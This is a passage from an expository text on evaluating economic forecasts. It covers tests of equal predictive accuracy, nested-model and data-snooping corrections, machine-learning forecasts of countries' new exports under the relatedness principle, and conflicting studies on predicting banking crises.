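| 0.5 | 5% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 34% |
| 0.85 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 41% |

An ideal test would show 5 percent throughout the middle column and 100 percent throughout the last. At an autocorrelation of 0.85, the test rejects about equally often whether or not the forecasts differ, so its result is worthless. (The true difference in mean squared error is the same in every row of the last column, but the losses also vary more when the predictor is persistent, which accounts for part of the fall.)

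A bad benchmark can be harder to beat by a statistically significant margin than a good one if its losses are strongly autocorrelated. Coroneo and Iacone forecast euro-area inflation with a simple autoregression over 44 quarters, from 2010 to 2020. Two quarters ahead, the autoregression's mean squared error was 0.35, compared with 1.02 for a ten-year rolling average and 1.42 for a constant forecast of 2 percent. They report that the test failed to reject equal accuracy despite these large differences at short horizons. The constant forecast's losses had an autocorrelation of 0.86 from one quarter to the next.

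Economists can reduce the false alarms with fixed-smoothing corrections. To estimate the long-run variance, they have to decide how many covariances to include, a number called the bandwidth. With a small bandwidth they miss some of the autocorrelation, and with a large one the estimate is noisy. The usual threshold of 1.96 ignores this noise. A fixed-smoothing test uses a large bandwidth *M* and raises the threshold to allow for the noise. For one common estimator, with *b* = *M*/*P*, it is approximately:

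*threshold = 1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³*

Shin and Schor apply this to professional forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter, for the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test favors the forecasters over a "no change" forecast with a statistic of 2.79, which is clearly significant. With a bandwidth of 9, the statistic is 2.26, below the threshold of 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant. The conclusion therefore depends on the bandwidth, which few readers would think to check.

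In their simulations with 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test wrongly rejected equal accuracy 16 percent of the time, and the corrected test 5 percent. Increasing the bandwidth without raising the threshold still left false rejections at 12 percent. Shin and Schor found that, after adjusting for false rejections, the correction did not meaningfully reduce the test's power. But the correction can't fix every comparison, since the test in the table above already used corrected thresholds.

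### When one model contains the other

Many forecasting comparisons in economics are between nested models, where one is a special case of the other. The historical average, for example, is Welch and Goyal's equation with *b* set to zero. If the true value of *b* is zero, the two models make the same forecast once they have enough data to estimate their coefficients precisely. The differences in loss and their variance then shrink to zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic approaches zero divided by zero. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2023), in *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates*, explain that the usual thresholds no longer apply.

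Limited data creates a second problem. If the true slope is zero, the larger model still has to estimate it, which adds 0.01 to its expected squared error in the earlier example with a single slope and 100 training observations. The larger model should therefore forecast slightly worse than the smaller one, so a tie is a sign that its extra variable has some value.

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in "Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models" (2007). They subtract the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error:

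*f = (small model's error)² − [(large model's error)² − (gap between forecasts)²]*

The economist then tests whether the average of *f* is greater than zero, usually with a one-sided threshold of 1.645. A little algebra shows what this measures:

*f = 2 × small model's error × (large model's forecast − small model's forecast)*

If the small model forecasts 2, the large model forecasts 2.5 and the outcome is 3, *f* is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. The average of *f* is positive if the large model tends to move the forecast in the right direction, even if it often overshoots.

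A model can therefore pass the test and still forecast worse. In the earlier example with a true slope of 0.08, the expected squared error was 1.01 for the larger model and 1.0064 for the smaller one. But the expected squared gap between their forecasts is 0.0164, so the expected value of *f* is 1.0064 − (1.01 − 0.0164) = 0.0128. The test correctly favors the larger model, because the true slope is not zero, but the smaller model is the better choice for forecasting with only 100 observations.

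### Testing the forecasting method

"Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability" (2006), by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, compares forecasting methods. A method includes the equation, the way it is estimated and the length of the estimation window. Errors from imprecise estimates count against a method because they affect the forecasts a user would get. "Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability" (2010), by Clark and McCracken, distinguishes this approach from testing which model would forecast better with its true coefficients.

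In the example with 100 training observations, the two methods are equally accurate if the true slope is 0.1, because ignoring the slope adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error and estimating it adds the same amount. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis of equal accuracy is then true, but Clark and West's null hypothesis of a zero slope is false. An economist testing a theory should usually prefer the Clark–West test, and a central bank choosing a forecasting method should usually prefer Giacomini and White's. Their approach also allows a conditional test of whether current information, such as the state of the economy, predicts which method will do better next.

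Giacomini and White keep the estimation window at a fixed length because the estimation error would gradually disappear in an expanding window. In practice, they often calculate the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic but interpret it differently. However, McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, found a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit as forecasts accumulate.

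A test of equal accuracy can mislead when the economist estimates a model once and never updates it. Suppose outcomes have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1. One method always forecasts 0, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. The other always forecasts the average of the first 25 observations, which adds 1/25 = 0.04. The methods are therefore equally accurate when averaged over all possible training samples. But the economist has only one training sample. If its average is 0.2, the second method's expected squared error will be 0.04 lower in every later period. The expected test statistic will then be about 2 after 400 forecasts and 10 after 10,000, by which point the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis that the methods are equally accurate on average, even though it is true.

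A rolling window avoids this permanent dependence on the first observations, but McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that the test then sometimes needs a very large bandwidth. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises a more basic objection to the conditional version by showing that, with a rolling window, two methods can't be equally accurate given everything known at the time. The conditional null hypothesis is false from the start, so rejecting it reveals little.

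### The best of many models

When an economist compares 20 useless models with a benchmark, the best one often looks significant by chance, just as the best of 20 useless variables would. If the models are independent, the economist has to raise the one-sided threshold for the best model from 1.645 to 2.8 to keep the chance of a false discovery at 5 percent.

Real models are rarely independent, because they use similar data and fail in the same recessions. Halbert White's "A Reality Check for Data Snooping" (2000) allows for this. The economist calculates how much each model beats the benchmark on average and records the largest improvement. She then creates thousands of artificial test periods by drawing blocks of consecutive dates from the real one, using the same dates for all the models to preserve their correlations. From each model's average improvement in an artificial period, she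 subtracts its average improvement in the real period, to impose the assumption that no model is better than the benchmark. She records the largest result for each artificial period. The *p*-value is the share of these results that exceed the largest improvement in the real period.

White's reality check treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding a few very poor models makes it harder for a good one to pass. Peter Reinhard Hansen tried to fix this in "A Test for Superior Predictive Ability" (2005). He divides each model's improvement by its standard error, so that an erratic model no longer dominates the comparison. He also stops assuming that models that did clearly worse than the benchmark are as good as it. If 15 of the 20 independent models are that bad, the threshold for the best model falls from 2.8 to about 2.3.

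Sometimes there is no natural benchmark, or the economist wants to know which rivals remain plausible. In "The Model Confidence Set" (2011), Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason start with all the models and test whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, they remove the worst performer and repeat the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best model with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

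Suppose four models have mean squared errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0. The procedure might remove only the last. The other three may differ in accuracy, and the one with an error of 1.2 could be the best of them, but the data are too noisy to tell. With a short test period, all four might remain. A large set doesn't identify a single best model, but it is more accurate than a ranking based on small differences.

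These methods correct only for the models the economist includes. Goyal and colleagues tested 46 predictors of stock returns. If all were useless, about two would be expected to pass a 5 percent test, so the few that survived need stronger evidence than a single predictor chosen in advance would.

### What a failure to reject means

When the test does not reject equal accuracy, the models may be equally good, or the test may lack the power to detect a difference. In the example with a long-run variance of 9, if the true difference in loss is 0.2, a test with 100 forecasts would detect it only about 10 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 1,770 forecasts, which is more than 440 years of quarterly data. If the loss differences were independent, 196 forecasts would be enough.

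In one of Shin and Schor's simulations of forecasts one period ahead, the real difference in mean squared error was roughly 3 percent. With 75 forecasts, most versions of the test detected it between 9 and 13 percent of the time, after adjusting for false rejections. With 1,000 forecasts, the same versions detected it about 75 to 81 percent of the time. Few comparisons of macroeconomic models have close to 1,000 forecasts, and rare events such as banking crises provide even less information.

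Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence of a real difference. If a test detects a real difference 10 percent of the time and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time when there is none, a significant result is only twice as likely with a real difference as without one. An economist who had put the chance of a real difference at one in five should raise it to one in three after a significant result.

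A confidence interval shows the uncertainty better than the words "not significant". In the example, the estimated difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. If the typical loss is 1, either model could be much better than the other, and the comparison provides little evidence about which one is. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would also include zero, but it would show that the models forecast almost equally well. That would be evidence against a theory that predicted a large improvement.

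## Forecasting which new products a country will export

Governments often want to know which industries their country could develop next. Many development economists rely on the principle of relatedness, the idea that countries tend to move into products similar to those they already make. But they measure similarity in many ways, and each group has tested its measure differently. In a 2021 preprint, revised for publication in 2023, Albora and colleagues proposed to "validate or falsify" these measures by using them to forecast countries' exports out of sample.

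### Measuring exports and similarity

Economists usually judge how competitive a country is in a product by its revealed comparative advantage (RCA):

*RCA = product's share of the country's exports / product's share of world exports*

If coffee makes up 2 percent of a country's exports and 0.5 percent of world exports, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in coffee is 4. By convention, a country is competitive in a product if its RCA is at least 1. The ratio puts small and large countries on the same scale, but it depends on everything else a country sells. Suppose oil makes up 80 percent of a country's exports and textiles 0.9 percent, and textiles are 1 percent of world exports. If the oil price halves, textiles rise to 1.5 percent of the country's exports. Ignoring the smaller change in world trade, its RCA in textiles rises from 0.9 to 1.5, even though it exports no more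 textiles than before.

The best-known measure of similarity comes from "The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations" (2007), by César Hidalgo, Bailey Klinger, Albert-László Barabási and Ricardo Hausmann. They reasoned that if the same countries export two products, the products probably require similar capabilities, such as skills, infrastructure and institutions. They defined the proximity of two products as:

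*proximity = countries competitive in both / countries competitive in the more widely exported one*

Measured by proximity, industrial ovens have more in common with newspapers than with electric heaters. Albora and Zaccaria (2022), in *Machine learning to assess relatedness*, counted 29 countries that were competitive in ovens in 2012, 30 in newspapers and 18 in both. Dividing the number competitive in both by the larger count gives a proximity of 18/30, or 0.60. Only 18 countries were competitive in heaters, and 10 of them were also competitive in ovens, so the proximity of heaters to ovens is 10/29, or 0.34.

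A country's density around a product is the sum of that product's proximities to everything the country already exports, divided by the sum of that product's proximities to all products. A density of 0.7 means the country already exports 70 percent of the product's neighbors, weighted by proximity.

The traditional evidence for relatedness is that countries more often start exporting products with a high density. *Shooting High or Low* (2018), for example, plots the probability of a new export within four years against density. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) expresses the principle as a positive and significant coefficient on relatedness in a regression. With hundreds of thousands of observations, a coefficient can be positive and significant but still of little use for forecasting. Suppose new exports appear in 0.7 percent of 200,000 cases with high density and 0.5 percent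 of 200,000 cases with low density. If the cases are independent, the difference is about eight standard errors, but a forecast based only on whether a case has high or low density would have a ROC-AUC of just 0.54.

### The forecasting task

Albora and colleagues used UN trade data on 169 countries and 5,040 products from 1996 to 2018. They used each country's RCA values in 2013 to predict which products it would be competitive in five years later. They trained a separate model for each product on pairs such as a country's exports in 2000 and whether it was competitive in that product in 2005. The last training outcomes were from 2013, so the training data did not overlap with the forecast period.

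Most of this task is easy because exports are persistent. A country that was competitive in a product in 1996 had about a 64 percent chance of still being competitive in it five years later, while a country that was not had a 4.7 percent chance of having become so. Many of those changes were small movements around the threshold for competitiveness, such as from 0.95 to 1.05.

Albora and colleagues therefore concentrated on "activations". A product is a candidate if the country's RCA in it was below 0.25 in every year from 1996 to 2013, and it counts as an activation if the RCA was at least 1 in 2018. They acknowledge that this rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it excludes cases like the textiles above. It also makes the task much harder. On all products together, the best algorithm got 89 percent of its ten most confident predictions for each country right. On activations alone, the best result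 in the same comparison was under 6 percent.

The benchmark ranked candidates by their RCA in 2013, so a product at 0.2 came ahead of one at 0.1. Albora and colleagues compared it with nine machine-learning algorithms, including a neural network and logistic regression. Random forests were among the most accurate, as were boosted trees, which build decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones.

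### Better forecasts without the country's own history

An algorithm trained on all 169 countries can learn to recognize individual countries. Italy's exports in 2013 resemble its exports in 2008, so the algorithm can find the earlier Italian examples and repeat their outcomes. To prevent this, Albora and colleagues divided the countries into 13 groups of 13 and made forecasts for each group using models trained on the other 156 countries.

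This improved the boosted trees' forecasts of activations, raising both F1 and the share of correct predictions in each country's top ten by more than 10 percent. The improvement is unexpected because the models had to forecast Italy's exports, for example, without using Italy's past, which is available to a real forecaster. The random forest got worse. Albora and colleagues suggest that boosted trees are better at learning how products relate to each other, while the forest depends more on recognizing countries and suffers from having less data. They did not test this explanation directly.

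The definition of an activation helps explain the improvement. A candidate is a product in which the country was never competitive up to 2013, so the outcome for that product is "no" in all 13 of the country's own training examples. An algorithm that can identify the country from its data will therefore predict "no". Leaving the country out of the training data removes those examples. The country's own history is much more useful on the full set of products, where repeating the past is usually right.

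### What the results table supports

The table gives the main results for activations in both versions of the study. The boosted trees' training data excluded the country being forecast, while the random forest's included it. Both versions use the same benchmark.

| Score | RCA benchmark | Boosted trees, 2021 | Random forest, 2021 | Boosted trees, 2023 | Random forest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
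| ROC-AUC | 0.592 | 0.676 | 0.697 | 0.698 | 0.724 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| F1 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Correct in each country's top ten | 3.9% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Precision | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Recall | 10.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Alarms raised | 11,676 | 6,925 | 8,292 | 5,865 | 5,249 |

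The preprint's table contradicts its claim that boosted trees scored best on all indicators. The random forest had a higher ROC-AUC, and the benchmark had the highest recall. The journal version excludes ROC-AUC and accuracy from the claim, but the benchmark still has the highest recall. It also gives the boosted trees' precision as 0.34, when 202 of their 5,865 positive predictions were correct. That is a precision of 0.034, slightly below the random forest's 0.035.

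The benchmark's higher recall is weak evidence in its favor, because it raised about twice as many alarms as the boosted trees of 2023. Only 2,561 of the 411,991 candidates, or 0.6 percent, were activations. The benchmark caught 3.6 times as many of them as the same number of random alarms would have, compared with 5.5 times for the boosted trees. As with banking crises, accuracy is a poor measure, because always answering "no" is 99.4 percent accurate, which is better than every method in the table.

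The alarm threshold was probably also chosen with hindsight. Albora and colleagues set it where F1 was highest, and they mention no separate data for choosing it in their main text, which suggests that they used the test set. That would have given every method the same kind of advantage, which should be small with so many activations. If the 2,561 activations were independent, it would raise the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate by only about 0.01 for a random ranking. The first two scores and the top-ten lists do not depend on the threshold.

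The algorithms' settings mattered more. Albora and colleagues mostly used default settings in the preprint and tuned them for the journal version. Tuning raised the forest's F1 from 0.039 to 0.048, which almost eliminated the boosted trees' lead. But it also lowered the share of the forest's top ten predictions that were correct, from 5.3 to 4.5 percent. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either algorithm over the other. The evidence that both beat the benchmark is more convincing, because they do so in both versions and on every score except recall.

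Even that lead comes from a single forecast date. The 2,561 activations all happened between 2013 and 2018, when the oil price fell sharply, so they are far from independent. In a separate exercise, Albora and colleagues trained the boosted trees on data up to 2008 and forecast one to ten years ahead. Precision on activations rose with the horizon because a country with more time is more likely to enter a predicted product, so precision at different horizons is not comparable.

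### The comparison with O'Clery and colleagues

In "Productive Ecosystems and the Arrow of Development" (2021), Neave O'Clery, Muhammed Yıldırım and Ricardo Hausmann proposed another network of products, the EcoSpace. They built it with data from 1984 to 2009 and used it to predict which products countries would start to export between 2010 and 2016, with a ROC-AUC of 0.715. Albora and colleagues tried to match this test in the preprint. They merged their products into broader categories, counted a product as a candidate if its RCA was below 0.1 in 2013, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.737 with a random forest.

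They warned against reading much into the higher score. The two studies classified products differently, had different test years, and used 26 years for the EcoSpace but 18 for the forest. Albora and colleagues also considered ROC-AUC a poor choice for such rare events.

The journal version replaced this comparison with a common test. Every method used the same broad product categories and the same data up to 2013 to forecast activations in 2018. The table shows four of the five methods.

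| Method | ROC-AUC | Precision-recall area | F1 | Correct in each country's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.689 | 0.015 | 0.042 | 4.9% |
| EcoSpace | 0.663 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 4.2% |
| Product Space (density) | 0.637 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 3.2% |
| Preferential attachment | 0.645 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 4.6% |

The forest's ROC-AUC is 0.048 lower than in the preprint's comparison. This drop is about twice the forest's lead over the EcoSpace in either test, so changing the target and the settings can affect the score more than switching between the two methods.

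Albora and colleagues emphasize that the forest won on every score, but preferential attachment also beat the Product Space on all four. This method multiplies the number of products a country exports by the number of countries that export the product, and ignores similarity. Within a single country, it therefore recommends the most widely exported products that the country lacks. Of its top five recommendations for each of 169 countries, 4.6 percent were correct, compared with 4.9 percent for the forest, a difference of about three products.

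### When similarity loses to "no change"

*Relatedness in the era of machine learning* (Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, covering exports, patents and scientific publications. For exports, the Product Space and a similar network did considerably worse than the RCA benchmark on F1 and on the precision of the 1,000 most confident predictions. Boosted trees scored 77 percent higher than the Product Space on F1 and 384 percent higher on top-1,000 precision.

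The rules differed from those of Albora and colleagues in a way that probably helped the benchmark. A product was a candidate if its RCA was below 0.5 in the year of the forecast, even if it had been higher earlier. The benchmark could pick out products at 0.49, which need only double their share to count as new, and products that had recently dipped below 0.5. About 3 percent of candidates became competitive within five years, compared with 0.6 percent under the stricter rule.

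The networks and the trees had another advantage. Tacchella and colleagues left whole countries out of the training data but included every year for the rest, even the year they were forecasting. The RCA benchmark had no such advantage, which makes it more striking that the networks did worse than it did.

They also replaced all the proximities with random numbers. The forecasts were still better than chance and, on some tasks, not much worse than those from the real networks. With random proximities, a country's density around any product is roughly the share of all products it exports. The forecast is therefore high for diversified countries and low for the rest, which works fairly well because diversified countries add more products. Much of a network's apparent success across countries may thus have nothing to do with similarity between products.

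Part of the trouble is a shortage of data. With 5,040 products there are about 12.7 million pairs, and economists have to estimate the proximity of each pair from data on 169 countries. The networks did relatively better on patents and publications, which have only a few hundred categories.

### Why decision trees do better

Density adds up proximities between pairs of products, so each additional export can only raise it. But exporting one product can be a sign that a country is less likely to export another. According to *Sapling Similarity* (2022), Zambia exports 6.4 percent of all products but only 3.7 percent of those that Japan exports, because Japan specializes in complex products and Zambia in raw materials. A decision tree can learn such negative relationships, or that two products matter only in combination.

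Albora and colleagues show a decision tree for electronic valves and tubes. It first splits the training examples by whether the country exports processed chromium. Of the 54 examples with chromium exports, 42 were followed by exports of valves and tubes, compared with 44 of the 1,038 without. The connection is sensible because chromium is used in cathode-ray tubes. However, the examples include seven years for each country, so the 42 successes could come from as few as six countries. Another branch splits on exports of goat hides, which looks like a coincidence. A random forest reduces the effect of such coincidences by averaging 100 trees.

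Trees lose some of their advantage if their inputs are too coarse. In *Identifying key products to trigger new exports*, Fessina, Albora and colleagues (2024) saved computing time by giving a random forest only a country's position in 97 broad sectors. Its F1 for activations was 0.033, below the RCA benchmark's 0.037, although it still did better on ROC-AUC and slightly better in the top ten.

### The same idea with better data

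Firms make products, and forecasts based on data about firms can differ from those based on data about countries. Albora and Zaccaria used the exports of 71,826 Italian firms. They trained a random forest on 20,000 of them, used another 20,000 to choose its settings, and tested it on the rest. For a firm that made coral jewelry, the Product Space built from country data predicted exports of molluscs, because countries with coral also have seafood. The random forest correctly predicted jewelry of precious metal. For a maker of large kitchens that already exported ovens, the Product Space suggested newspapers, in line with the proximity of 0.60, while the random forest correctly suggested electric heaters.

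The overall results agree with these selected examples. With firm data, 40 percent of the forest's 1,000 most confident predictions were right, compared with 21 percent for the Product Space and 16 percent for the RCA benchmark. So the Product Space beat the benchmark once Albora and Zaccaria built it from firm data. The difference between the forest and the Product Space hardly shows in their ROC-AUCs, which were 0.936 and 0.919. A forest trained on firm data also forecast countries' exports better than the Product Space built from country data, though not as well as a forest trained on country data.

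Li and Neffke (2023), in *Evaluating the Principle of Relatedness*, searched much more widely, combining different ways of measuring an industry's presence, its similarity to other industries and its density into 32,480 specifications. They used each to predict employment in 415 industries across 927 American cities, as well as its growth between 2011 and 2019. They fitted the specifications on part of the data and scored them on the rest, repeating this with 100 different splits. The training and test sets covered the same years, so the exercise tests whether a pattern holds in held-out data, but not whether it predicts the future.

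Most specifications supported the principle. For employment levels, 88 percent outperformed the median of a set of models with random similarities, and for growth 78 percent did. But the median specification raised the out-of-sample *R*² by only 2 to 3 percent of its value compared with a model without density, for example from 0.666 to about 0.68 for levels. For growth, even the best specification reached only 0.076, compared with 0.060 without density.

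The search also shows how easily a researcher could pick a lucky specification. The best one for predicting levels did poorly on growth, and the best one for growth was not among the leaders on levels. Only between 1 and 2 percent of specifications ranked in the top tenth on both tasks, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance if the two rankings were unrelated. Specifications that measured similarity by which industries share a city did better. When these recorded only whether an industry was present, about 6 percent ranked in the top tenth on both tasks.

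The formula of Hidalgo and colleagues also ranked higher when its similarities came from city data instead of country data. It went from outranking 62 percent of specifications for levels and 51 percent for growth to outranking about 93 percent for both.

### Whether the idea or the measure failed

Tacchella and colleagues considered two explanations for why the networks forecast less accurately than their rivals. Relatedness might be unimportant for how countries develop, or economists might be measuring it badly. This is Duhem's problem again, since a forecast from density depends on both the economic idea and assumptions about how to measure it. They strongly favor the second explanation, and most of the evidence supports them. Li and Neffke kept the formula and improved its ranking by changing the data, which would be odd if relatedness were unimportant.

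Tacchella and colleagues also used random forests to build a new measure of similarity, in which two products are close if the forests predict that the same countries will export them. They then calculated density from these distances in the usual way, which improved the precision of the top 1,000 export forecasts by up to 230 percent compared with the Product Space. Fessina and colleagues made a similar map by grouping products for which the same sectors were useful predictors. It forecast about as well as the forest used to build it. Forecasts from both maps can be explained because they use only the distances between products. Boosted trees still forecast exports better, so similarity between pairs of products leaves out some information that helps predict exports.

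But forecasting success is weaker evidence for the usual explanation of relatedness, that similar products need the same capabilities. Li and Neffke found that density also helped to predict employment in public services and in industries based on natural resources, whose locations depend heavily on government decisions and geology. If a coal deposit counts as a capability, the theory rules out very little. Decision trees may likewise use a country's exports as a sign that it is rich, tropical or highly diversified.

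A more direct test would give the same algorithm two sets of inputs. The first would contain only the number of products a country exports and the number of countries that export each product. The second would add which products the country exports. If the extra information did not improve the forecasts within each country, that would be strong evidence against the principle of relatedness. The near tie between the forest and preferential attachment in the top-five lists suggests that the improvement might be small, at least with broad product categories.

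Economists have continued to use density since these contests. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) uses it to estimate how likely a country is to become competitive in a product, while *Vulnerabilities and capabilities in the EU Automotive industry* (2025) adopts the machine-learning approach of Albora and colleagues. Density can be a reasonable description of a country's economy, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* shows that a model of shared capabilities implies the positive relationship that economists find in regressions. It is much less useful for predicting which industries will succeed. Li and Neffke looked for city industries that jumped from an RCA below 0.25 to one above 1, a change much like an activation. Among the industries that were smallest relative to the prediction, 3.36 percent made the jump, compared with 2.68 percent of all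 industries.

Density is also a weak benchmark for new measures. In Tacchella and colleagues' export test, it forecast less accurately than current RCA, so a measure that beats density may still do worse than a forecast of "no change". *Scarce or Missed Opportunities?* (2026), a study of Latin America, uses density as a benchmark to judge what the experience of similar countries adds to a country's own capabilities.

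## Opposite verdicts on predicting banking crises

Albora and colleagues could test their export forecasts on 2,561 activations, but banking crises are so rare that economists have to compare models on a few dozen. Central banks use forecasts of these crises, known as early warnings, to decide when to make banks hold more capital. Two careful studies reach opposite conclusions about which forecasting method to trust.

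Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) found in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of economic indicators into a probability, predicted crises better than random forests and three other machine-learning methods. With all ten of their indicators, the regression gave a warning in 45 of the 60 quarters that should have had one and raised 35 false alarms in the other 241. The random forest gave 10 correct warnings and 41 false alarms. Relative usefulness was 0.605 for the regression and −0.003 for the forest, which means a policymaker would have done slightly better without the forest's warnings. *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

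Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, found that most machine-learning methods beat logistic regression. The best method, extremely randomized trees (a kind of random forest that picks its split points partly at random), had a ROC-AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.822 for the regression. With thresholds that caught 80 percent of pre-crisis years, the trees raised a false alarm in 18 percent of calm years and the regression in 31 percent. About 27 percent of the trees' alarms would then be right, compared with 18 percent of the regression's.

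### Where the two studies differ

| Choice | Beutel and colleagues | Bluwstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 countries, quarterly, 1970–2016 | 17 countries, yearly, 1870–2016 |
| Crises | 22 | 49 |
| Right time for a warning | 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis | 1 or 2 years before a crisis |
| Pre-crisis observations | 171 of 1,780 | 95 of 1,249 |
| Indicators | 10, mostly domestic | 12, including two global averages |
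| Removing trends | Mostly gaps from a one-sided HP trend | Mostly two-year changes, often relative to GDP |
| Test | Recursive evaluation from 2005 | Five random folds |
| Main score | Relative usefulness | ROC-AUC |

Some of these differences explain little of the disagreement. The trees still beat the regression when Bluwstein and colleagues switched to HP gaps (0.85 to 0.81) and when they extended the warning period to three or four years. The regression still beat the forest when Beutel and colleagues switched to growth rates, with a relative usefulness of 0.485 against −0.046. But each team kept its own way of splitting the data in these checks, so the split is a likely source of the disagreement.

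Both teams also made many choices before comparing the methods. Joseph (2019), a co-author of the second study, listed them in a presentation: how to transform the data, which indicators to include, over how many years to measure changes, and how early a warning should come. The choice of algorithm came last. Making the earlier choices on the same data gives every method some benefit of hindsight, but it does not obviously favor the trees.

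### What counts as a crisis

Beutel and colleagues took most of their crises from a database compiled by European central banks and regulators, who identified candidates partly from a statistical measure of financial stress and then checked them against qualitative criteria. Beutel and colleagues kept only crises with at least partly domestic origins, because their models cannot represent a crisis that spreads from abroad.

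Bluwstein and colleagues used the Jordà-Schularick-Taylor Macrohistory Database, whose definition of a crisis covers bank runs and large losses that lead to public intervention, bankruptcies or forced mergers. It lists a German crisis in 2008 because German banks were heavily exposed abroad, even though German credit had been falling relative to GDP. The other study lists German crises only in 1974 and 2001. A warning for Germany in 2006 could therefore be correct in one study and a false alarm in the other. Including imported crises like Germany's also makes global indicators more useful.

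When Beutel and colleagues switched to a crisis database by Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, their results changed more than in any other check. The regression's relative usefulness fell to 0.527 and the forest's rose to 0.062. With that database, 68 percent of the test observations were pre-crisis quarters, so the test was a weak measure of false alarms in calm times.

Both studies leave out the crises themselves, because an economy in crisis or recovering from one resembles neither a calm economy nor one approaching a crisis. Bluwstein's team drops the year in which a crisis starts and the next four years. Beutel's team drops every crisis quarter and the four quarters before each crisis, when a warning would come too late for policymakers to act on. A real forecaster knows when a crisis is under way, but not that one will start within a year, and so could not leave out those four quarters.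 Beutel's team also drops the last three years, for which the outcome was not yet known, leaving only 301 of about 650 country-quarters in the test period.

### A fit too good to be true

On the data used to fit the models, the forest had scored a relative usefulness of 0.990, compared with 0.511 for the regression. Beutel and colleagues use an example to explain why such a high score is a warning sign. Suppose the true probability of a crisis is 80 percent in half of all cases and 20 percent in the other half. A forecaster who knows these probabilities will still miss 20 percent of crises and raise false alarms in 20 percent of calm cases, for a relative usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 has probably fitted chance patterns in the data.

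The results for smaller sets of indicators support this explanation. With only credit, house prices and share prices, the forest's ROC-AUC on the test set was 0.730, almost the same as the regression's 0.737. Adding the other seven indicators raised the regression's ROC-AUC to 0.852 and lowered the forest's to 0.521, barely better than chance. The study says that with the three indicators, every machine-learning method did significantly worse than the regression on all three scores, but its own table shows no significant difference between the forest and the regression in ROC-AUC or Brier score.

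A few of the ROC-AUCs in that table are also hard to believe. With macroeconomic indicators alone, the forest raised false alarms in 66 of 241 calm quarters and missed all 60 pre-crisis quarters. If the threshold was fixed, those 66 calm quarters ranked above every pre-crisis quarter, so the ROC-AUC could not exceed 0.73, but the table gives 0.771. A threshold that moved over time might explain the discrepancy, as might software that automatically reverses a ranking that is worse than chance. In either case, the forest still performed badly on these indicators, with a relative usefulness of −0.274.

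### Two defenses of two splits

Beutel and colleagues argue that cross-validation overstates the accuracy of flexible methods when observations depend on each other. They discuss a study of European crises in which Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken used cross-validation and reported a ROC-AUC of 0.94 for a random forest and 0.84 and 0.93 for two logistic regressions. Values this close to 1 suggest that the test was too easy. Beutel and colleagues also warn against using the same folds to tune and score a model, a problem Bluwstein's team avoided with nested cross-validation.

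Bluwstein and colleagues reply, in effect, that a recursive test, which runs in time order, contains too few crises to tell the methods apart. They also consider the global financial crisis of 2007–2008 unusual because of the role of worldwide credit growth. The data end soon after that crisis, so a recursive test can hardly show whether a model has learned from it.

Beutel's own results suggest that crises do differ between periods. A logistic regression fitted to data from before mid-2005 had a relative usefulness of 0.692 on later data. When the regression was fitted only to the later data and used to "predict" the earlier crises, it scored 0.273. Part of this drop comes from the much smaller training set and its unusually high share of pre-crisis quarters.

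Bluwstein and colleagues checked how much the design of the folds mattered for their best method:

| Observations that must share a fold | ROC-AUC of extremely randomized trees |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| The two years before the same crisis (main result) | 0.87 |
| All countries in the same year | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.77 |

The trees beat the regression by at least 0.04 with all four designs, so dependence between observations raised the score considerably without changing which model did better. The team attributes the sharp drop in the last row mainly to the global financial crisis. The strictest folds keep nearly all of that crisis together, so a model cannot learn about the danger of global credit growth from one country and apply the lesson to another, which an economist in 2006 could not have done either.

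The two global indicators could also cause leakage. If every country had the same value for global credit growth in a given year, that value would identify the year, just as the oil price can. To show this, the team shuffled the global values between years, which removed their economic meaning, and trained the trees on those values alone. The trees still had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, as high as the regression's with all 12 real indicators.

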